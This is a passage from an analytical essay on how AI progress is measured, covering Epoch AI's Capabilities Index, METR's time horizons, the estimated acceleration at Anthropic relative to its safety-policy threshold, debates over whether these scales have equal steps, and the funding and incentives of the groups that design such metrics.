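Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope $\alpha_b$ measures how quickly scores change around that point.

This is METR's success curve with the benchmark's difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. METR gets task lengths from people, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

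Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates closely matched models better, but only for a short time.

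A made-up example shows how the method compares models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope. Model A has a score only on the easier one, model C only on the harder one, and model B on both.

1. A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B scores 80%, which puts it some distance above A. Call that distance one step.
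2. B scores 20% on the harder benchmark, so it is one step below that benchmark's difficulty.
3. C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so it is one step above B and two steps above A.

The scores alone do not determine how many points a step is worth, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C are fixed at those values here, a step is worth 10 points and B is at 140.

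### Adding a third benchmark

Suppose all three models take a third benchmark. A, B and C should score 20%, 50% and 80% if its difficulty is 140. But B's developer has trained it heavily on this kind of work, and B also scores 80%.

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Index from two | Third benchmark | Index from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | no score | 130 | 20% | 130 |
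| B | 80% | 20% | 140 | 80% | 144 |
| C | no score | 50% | 150 | 80% | 150 |

No set of positions fits all seven scores exactly any more. The last column minimises the squared errors in log-odds, which puts B at 144. That is a compromise, since it predicts scores of 84%, 25% and 70% for B instead of the actual 80%, 20% and 80%. (Epoch AI's real fit also estimates each benchmark's slope and how noisy its scores are, so it needs many more models with scores on several benchmarks.)

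The result also depends on what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions stay the same. Splitting the third benchmark in this example would raise B from 144 to nearly 146.

When one of the two fixed models does unusually well on a benchmark, the number of points a step is worth changes. Suppose B scores the expected 50% on the third benchmark and C scores 94%. C is now about 2.7 steps above A, but its score is fixed at 150, so a step shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. B falls to 138.5 even though it did as well as expected. Two later models that had been 12 points apart would now be 9 apart, if the new scores did not otherwise affect them. Every slope on the chart would also shrink by a quarter, so progress would look slower in points, but the ratio between an early and a late slope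 would stay the same.

The fixed models matter in practice too. In the units of Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 a year. GPT-5 at its high setting is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the October version. Setting that gap to 20 points turns 0.55 units into 13 points a year with the June version and 16 with the October one. (Epoch AI actually fixes GPT-5 at its medium setting, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.)

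### Choosing the benchmarks and the scores

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also needs scores between 0 and 1, which excludes Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena. These criteria are sensible, but developers have the most reason to train for widely used benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

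Developers may report only favorable results for their models, so Epoch AI includes its own tests and leaderboards that publish every result. This probably removes much of the bias from selective reporting. It doesn't help when a developer has trained a model specifically to score well on a benchmark, a practice that Epoch AI says may be more common among open-weight models.

Many models can work at several levels of effort. Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on its best score on each benchmark, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a reanalysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. The reanalysis treats each effort level as a separate entry. Taking the best score makes sense for judging what a model can do, but the best score is partly luck. Suppose a model has four settings that are equally good, and scores typically vary by 3 percentage points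 from run to run. The best of the four would be about 3 percentage points too high on average, which corresponds to 0.6 of an index point on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. If newer models come with more settings, this bias makes the trend slightly too steep.

Most models also lack scores on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is a poor measure of how far above or below the benchmark's difficulty a model is. With the slope in the example, a model that scores 90% is 16 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99% is 33 points above it. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. Under this rule, a very strong new model may not get an index score until it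 has been tested on enough hard benchmarks.

Even models with enough scores can have wide intervals. Epoch AI puts o1-mini, the first model on its trend line, which rises 14 points a year, at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval spans about four months of progress. It matters less for the slope, because 12 other models are on the line. If the 13 models were evenly spaced in time, moving o1-mini to the bottom of its interval would steepen the line by a little under one point a year. The two fixed models have no intervals because Epoch AI sets their scores, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

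### How well the trend holds up

Ho and colleagues tested several of these choices on the 2025 version of the method, which used a least-squares fit. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark, so the results may not apply exactly to the current version.

The most relevant test estimated the rate of progress 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the main estimate, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks could therefore make progress look about 20% slower or 15% faster. METR's January revision of its task suite changed the growth rate by 26%, so the two measures seem about equally sensitive to which tests they include.

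But the random subsets are all drawn from benchmarks that Epoch AI chose, so if the whole collection leans towards mathematics, most of the subsets will too. The test shows that no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend, but it can't show what the trend would be in a collection with more design, teaching or management tasks.

Ho and colleagues also checked for signs that developers had trained for particular benchmarks. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine on which a major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

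This is only weakly reassuring. With 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Publishing a score is also an imperfect sign that a developer trained for a benchmark, since a developer could train on similar material without reporting a result. Finally, the researchers measured an average gap, but the slope would be wrong only if the gap changed over time.

A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve. Requiring fewer scores per model produced more outliers but similar overall results, and so did using a different benchmark to set the scale.

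Including data from before 2023 had the largest effect on the slope, lowering it from 0.55 units a year to 0.42. The main analysis leaves those years out because they have few scores and their models are less relevant to current progress. As with METR's trend, the starting date affects the estimate at least as much as the details of the tests do.

### Scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. A model that scored 167 in both fields would rank below GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and above it in software engineering.

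The six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But the gap describes GPT-6 Astra relative to other models. Epoch AI scales all the domain scores to the same level as the general index, so these scores can't show whether AI as a whole is further along in mathematics than in software.

A model can also get a domain score from only two benchmarks in that field. In June 2026, Epoch AI's published rules set no other condition, but Epoch now requires both scores to be between 5% and 95%. All the mathematics and software benchmarks are also part of the general index, while many of the cybersecurity benchmarks are not.

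Epoch AI has also published an overall score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, three points above the 166. It refits the whole index as new results arrive and warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. The gap could come from a refit, though three points is a lot for a slight shift, or from new scores for GPT-6 Astra itself.

Readers should compare only scores from the same version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is five points above one of these figures and eight above the other, a lead of four or seven months, respectively. Scores on different indices are even harder to compare. Kinniment and colleagues cover the modelling of another measure, the MCI, in an appendix to METR's November 20 update. Readers should not treat an MCI value as an ECI value unless the two measures share a scale and enough of the same tests.

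### More than one kind of ability

A single number works best when a model that is better at one thing is usually better at everything, which is roughly true of AI models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single-number method of Ho and colleagues explained an average of 81% of the variation.

The exceptions follow a pattern by model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly what the index measures. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision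 and mathematics.

A second component can change the slope of the index as well as the ranking. Suppose models gain 18 points a year in coding and 8 in everything else. The index rises by nearly 15 points a year if coding benchmarks carry two-thirds of the weight, and by about 11 if they carry one-third. Epoch AI could therefore make progress look faster by adding more coding benchmarks, even if the rate of improvement in both areas stayed the same.

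The problem is much more obvious when people take the tests too. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. No single scale can produce both orderings. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, an earlier attempt to put people on the index, dealt with this by dropping 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ones that made average people look far more capable in technical fields than they are.

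The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's reanalysis uses four abilities instead of one. The expected score becomes

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s level in ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and legacy QA (older question-answering tests).

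How models rank against people depends heavily on the ability being measured. By late August 2026, the best models outperformed every group of people in scientific knowledge. They were roughly level with skilled generalists in agentic capabilities, and probably better than average people but worse than experts in fluid intelligence. The lab points out that the lead in scientific knowledge reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored only 43%.

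A model with four abilities predicted left-out scores better than a model with one, by about 30 times the margin of error. This is strong evidence that one ability is too few, but much weaker evidence for these particular four, because the table of scores was only 6% full and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis found two different sets of abilities. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

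The assumption about new releases is a particular problem for measuring progress because it builds part of the trend into the analysis. It raises the estimates for later models, and raises them more when the gap between releases is longer. The data can outweigh the assumption when a model has many scores, but the assumption may determine the result when a model has few. Epoch AI's own index uses no assumption about release dates, which is a good reason to prefer it for measuring the speed of progress, even though it has only one dimension.

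### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before relies on a composite index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, reports that the company's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these scores with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap so little that AECI scores are not directly comparable to public ones.

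The measure of acceleration is the ratio of two slopes, one before and one after a chosen date. This avoids having to decide how much progress a point represents, because stretching the whole scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. The choice of benchmarks, models and dates still affects the ratio.

METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 means that Anthropic made about 13 months of progress in the past year, measured at its earlier pace, while 2.9 means it made nearly three years of progress. The low end is well below the statistical interval, so someone who looked only at that interval would be too confident that progress had sped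 up a lot.

Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case Anthropic's own trend exaggerates the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less relevant to Anthropic. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks and so inflates its scores relative to Epoch AI's. That would distort the slope ratio only if Anthropic had started doing it more.

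The choice of models also affects the result. According to Globaia, METR's ratio is higher than the one in Anthropic's documentation mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Those models are the most relevant for judging Anthropic's current pace, but outsiders can't test them.

A one-off jump can also look like faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If a single larger model had added 5 points halfway through the year and nothing else had changed, a straight line fitted to that year's scores would rise by about 22 points, or 1.5 times the earlier rate. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, about halfway through the period. METR argued that a jump alone does not explain the data. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times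 the earlier one also fit quite well, which would still be a substantial acceleration but less than a doubling.

METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the index's statistical interval, which seems right given these results. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and AI use, but the numbers come from the index, and because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have little else to check the estimate against. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

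The index cannot show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Based on other evidence, it guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's central judgment supports that reading, but the index estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold and the all-developer estimate is well below it. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may therefore depend on which models and benchmarks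 go into the index.

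## Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If points are easier to gain higher on the scale, steady improvement will look like acceleration.

### Ranks and distances

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, one can also compare differences. Going from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as large a step as going from 30 to 40, and this is still true in Fahrenheit. Changing the units of an interval scale $x$ means replacing it with

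$$y = m\,x + c, \qquad m > 0$$

which multiplies every difference by $m$ and leaves the ratio between any two differences unchanged. An ordinal scale stays equally valid under any increasing function, including one that stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

Such a function can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every year, and its success curve has METR's average slope of 0.6:

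| Year | Horizon (hours) | Doublings since year 1 | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 86% |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, but progress speeds up when measured in hours, is steady in doublings and slows down in success rates. A suitable choice of scale can turn any trend that keeps rising into a straight line. For example, if each model's score were the date when AI first reached its level, progress would always be one year per year. Anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale over the others.

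Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. On that basis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. If a point above the April 2024 level represented about half as much capability as a point below it, progress would not have accelerated.

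People's impressions don't clearly support the idea that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found it less impressive. The researchers suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the gain less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models were unreliable.

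A bend of this size is hard to establish even on an agreed scale. Ho and colleagues ran an automatic test for accelerations on the real data and found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the same test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

The problem is worse for single benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard maths problems. A model that scores 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor has solved 60 more problems. It may be much better at maths, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. Lizka is more comfortable with METR's time horizon because it estimates a real-world quantity. But equal increases in hours can still represent unequal gains in ability, which can be checked using METR's data.

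### How difficulty rises with task length

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed the 228 tasks in TH1.1, using results from 26 models. In the simpler of their two versions, the log-odds that model $j$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

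Here $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function can take any smooth shape that never decreases, but is the same for every model. With $f(x) = x$, this becomes METR's curve with the same slope for every model. Barry had tried flexible curves for METR, but they did no better than a common slope, probably because each model had its own curve.

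In the fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be above or below what $f$ predicts. Tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. An agent's repeated runs on a task usually end the same way, and this version accounts for that too.

The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. If difficulty rises a third as fast there as elsewhere, for example, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a third as much extra ability as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

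A flexible curve always fits the data it was tuned on at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested predictions on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for every group. They scored the predictions in four ways:

- The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily.
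- The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result.
- The 50% horizon score charges equally for a failure on a task shorter than the model's horizon and a success on a longer one.
- The 80% horizon score charges four times as much for a failure on a shorter task as for a success on a longer one.

They calculated each score with three weightings, one counting every task equally, one counting every task family equally, and one using METR's compromise between the two. Both of their versions beat the common-slope curve in all 12 comparisons. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The new method therefore changes estimates for GPT-4-era models more than those for the latest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry's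 March note, had suggested that separating a task's difficulty for AI from the time it takes humans was unlikely to move results outside METR's confidence intervals, but it did for some of the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

### When a time horizon is a good measure of ability

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask before treating a time horizon as a measure of capability:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work we care about?
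2. Is one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough to predict the results?
3. Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and is it measured well?
4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Is that relationship the same across the whole range, so that equal steps mean equal gains?

They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes, which is a lot to assume given the problems with METR's task selection and human times. They then propose two plots for checking the last two.

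One plot shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty, with the curve $f$ drawn through the points. Human time predicts difficulty well where the curve is steep and poorly where it is flat. If the steepness changes, multiplying the horizon by the same factor represents different gains in ability at different points on the curve. On METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes.

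The other plot shows models' predicted success rates by release date, with a line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 has therefore improved very little on tasks of any length, even though that is nearly two doublings.

None of this contradicts the exponential growth in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates $\alpha_j$, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The estimates match those horizons more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. They think this is because METR's straight-line fit uses results from the whole suite, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's numbers may be a better measure of general ability on the suite than of the task length at which a model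 succeeds half the time.

Ability and METR's horizons rose together, which weakens one explanation for the 2024 speed-up. If horizons had risen quickly only because models were crossing an easy range, ability should have risen more steadily than horizons did.

The match may not last as METR adds longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly for tasks longer than 30 hours. Horizons could jump without much gain in ability if difficulty again barely rises over some range of task lengths, and progress could appear to stall if difficulty rises steeply.

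### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. This is the post that attributed the 2024 acceleration to a possible flaw shared by the ECI and METR's horizons.

He begins by saying that claims about the speed of progress, or the size of a leap, need a scale with equal steps. A test score is an imperfect measure of the skill being tested, which is in turn an imperfect stand-in for the ability people care about. A ranking can still be right despite both imperfections, but the distances between scores are accurate only if both relationships are almost exact. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

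Lewis then argues that the ECI's distances come from the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes. If the best model scores 50%, 80% and 95% on a benchmark in successive years, the second gain in capability is 12% larger than the first on the S-curve. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability, the second gain is half as large as the first. Both fit the data of Ho and colleagues about equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the line, so the data can't show which is right. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because models' ECI scores are so evenly spread that replacing them with ranks hardly changes the chart.

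Lewis is more worried that Epoch AI assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark. If the curves for chess puzzles and coding tests can differ in shape, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it switched to a Bayesian fit in November 2026, three months after Lewis's post. But its *Methodology* still uses the same S-curve for every benchmark, with a separate difficulty and slope for each, so the switch does not resolve his objection.

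The choice of benchmarks could distort the trend. Researchers design benchmarks to separate current models, and many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Lewis suspects that this tilted the index towards what the new models do best. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, as a tilt would produce, but he admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. New benchmarks may simply be better at separating models, in which case the index already allows for it. Older benchmarks may also appear to have shallower slopes because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top on them.

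Lewis argues that hours are no better as a measure of capability, even though they have a true zero and a natural unit. He gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He thinks the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons may correspond to roughly linear growth in ability. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

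This is a good argument against reading exponential horizons as exponential capability. It doesn't undermine METR's doubling time, which already treats each doubling as an equal step. Lewis separately objects to the 2024 bend in that trend. He thinks HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the very short SWAA tasks do. If so, a steady gain in ability would look faster once models had mastered SWAA. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis can't rule this out, because it uses the same slope $\beta$ for all tasks.

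### Replies and proposed tests

The replies on the EA Forum were mostly friendly. One commenter wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics you're talking about agrees." Another was certain that the ECI and METR's horizon measure the same thing in different units, so that steady gains on one are exponential gains on the other. Ho and colleagues give this some support, since their index predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85. But Lewis had already made much the same point, and two measures can agree closely even if their steps are uneven in the same way.

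A third commenter questioned his comparison with temperature. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where people calibrate them to agree, and even the Kelvin scale may not be the natural one for every purpose. Engineers get by with models that predict the outcomes they need, and they keep testing those models. On this view, the ECI has to predict something useful, such as whether a model can complete a particular kind of work, whether or not it is the true scale of capability.

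Lewis prefers economic measures because they at least count something people care about. The commenter who said that everyone agrees also liked revenue, but pointed out that if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. A trend can therefore be unsafe to extrapolate even when the scale has equal steps.

The most useful reply proposed ways to test the ECI's acceleration:

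- Refit the index with other curves in place of the S-curve, and see whether the acceleration remains.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model.
- Let a benchmark's slope depend on whether the benchmark came before or after the model.

Lewis expected the acceleration to still appear with a different curve and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not count either result as proof that the acceleration was real, but if it failed either test, he would take that as much stronger evidence against it. This is a little too strict, because an equally large acceleration on older benchmarks would make his most specific claim, that new benchmarks suit new models, hard to maintain. However, strong new models score near 100% on many old benchmarks, so this test would have the least data on the models that matter most.

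He also suggested simulating benchmarks with differently shaped curves to see how much the shapes must differ to create a false acceleration. If slight differences are enough, the ECI's bend is weak evidence of a real acceleration, but if it takes differences much larger than those in the real data, the bend is probably genuine.

### What an ordinal scale can support

If Lewis is right and the ECI only ranks models, claims about which model is better still hold, as do claims about when AI first reached a given level and how many months one developer lags another. If one company reaches a level in March and another reaches it in September, the second is six months behind under any rescaling that preserves the ranking, and one can check whether the lag grows at later levels.

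Even ranking models assumes that they differ mainly along one dimension. Lizka mentions two Gemini 3 models, one of which solved more of FrontierMath's easier problems while the other solved more of the hardest. Which is better at maths depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

METR's doubling times are also meaningful as statements about task length, because hours are a real unit. We can say that the horizon on METR's tasks is doubling faster than it used to, or forecast when it will reach 167 hours, but neither claim by itself shows that capability is growing faster. The forecast assumes that the trend will stay straight on a logarithmic scale, which has to be judged by how well such trends have predicted later models.

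An ordinal scale can't support claims that one release was a bigger gain than another, that a model is twice as capable, or that progress on the ECI has sped up. But the ECI is probably somewhere between ordinal and interval. Lewis accepts that people can roughly compare large gaps, and that capability is closer to linear in ECI points than in some absurd transformation of them. A large acceleration is therefore more believable than a precise ratio. The 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic would disappear if recent points on its index represented about half as much capability as earlier ones. It would pass the twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if they represented only about 5% more, which nobody can currently rule out.

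## Whether the designers of a metric can credibly report its trend

METR and Epoch AI each design a measure of AI progress, gather the data for it and then publish the trend. A sceptic can argue from four premises that nobody should take such a trend on trust:

1. The designers have real discretion over the measurement.
2. They can use it to move the headline figure by an amount that matters.
3. They have a stake in the result, or expect a particular one.
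4. Outsiders cannot detect the effect or correct for it.

Motivated choice is more likely than fraud. An analyst with several reasonable options settles, perhaps without noticing, on the one that gives a welcome answer, so the argument does not depend on dishonesty. Fraud would mean inventing runs or altering scores, and even Nathan Witkin, who calls METR's human baselines "awful" in his article for Transformer, does not accuse the group of that.

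Analysts with no preferred result can still introduce bias if they choose their method after seeing the data. The trend lines that start in 2024 are an example. If the speed-up had come a year earlier, analysts would probably have started the lines in 2023 and found a steep slope there.

Checking selectively for mistakes can do similar damage. Some of a model's failures come from faulty tasks, and some of its successes come from cheating. An analyst who double-checks only surprising results will excuse failures when a model scores below the trend and disqualify successes when it scores above. Both corrections leave the model's score closer to the trend than it should be.

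### How much room the designers have

David Rein, who co-wrote METR's original paper on time horizons, acknowledged in a podcast interview (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that there were several reasonable ways to decide how long a task takes people. He could see the case for using failed attempts, but thought METR would need more people per task to do it well. He also thought the number of actions a task requires would be a reasonable alternative to time, though harder to estimate.

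Rein said METR concentrates on software because the risks it worries about most depend on AI's skill at software, cybersecurity and AI research, because AI developers put more effort into those fields, and because a program can score the work. He accepted that it was legitimate to object that this focus leads METR to overestimate what AI can do in other fields. Although none of his reasons involves wanting a steep trend, METR did choose a field where it had grounds to expect fast progress.

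A metric designer's decisions can change the reported trend a lot. The January 2026 revision of METR's tasks raised the measured growth rate by 26%. The doubling time in METR's data is 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on whether the trend line starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. At those rates, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in 17, 11 or 8 months.

An analyst could also shift the trend substantially through small choices. Suppose equally defensible analyses give doubling times that scatter around 130 days with a standard deviation of 13 days. The shortest of five will average about 115 days, and the shortest of 20 about 106. An analyst who always reported the shortest would make progress look 13% to 23% faster, and a reviewer could not object to any individual choice.

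Whether that matters depends on the claim. Horizons grew 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3, and that growth would still be large if the growth rate were off by 23%. But METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, and the threshold in the company's safety policy is 2, so a small design choice could decide whether Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

### Who pays for the work

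Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. The donors include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free tokens from these companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

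The rule on donations from employees used to be looser. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that the group was open to donations from individual employees, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. She described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited free access to models as another example.

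Epoch AI takes money from AI companies. Its public list of collaborations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Most of its money comes from grants. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds a lot of work on AI risk, has given about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most.

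Google DeepMind supported the research behind the ECI, which Epoch AI disclosed in the post that announced the index. This is the most direct link between a developer's money and a headline trend. Google would benefit from an index that ranked its Gemini models highly, and the choice of benchmarks could affect their ranking, since Gemini models do better than expected on some tests and worse on others. A biased ranking would be a problem, but it would not necessarily distort the trend for the whole industry, and Google gets no obvious benefit from making that trend steeper or shallower.

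METR and Epoch AI have close ties, though readers sometimes treat agreement between them as confirmation from two independent groups. Schmidt Sciences has supported both, and Epoch worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Jean-Stanislas Denain, second author on the paper behind the ECI, is now on METR's technical staff. These ties make shared assumptions more likely, but they don't make either measure wrong.

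### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's best-known failure to disclose funding was its release of the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. It added an acknowledgement to the paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored above 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

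Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the agreement with OpenAI had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

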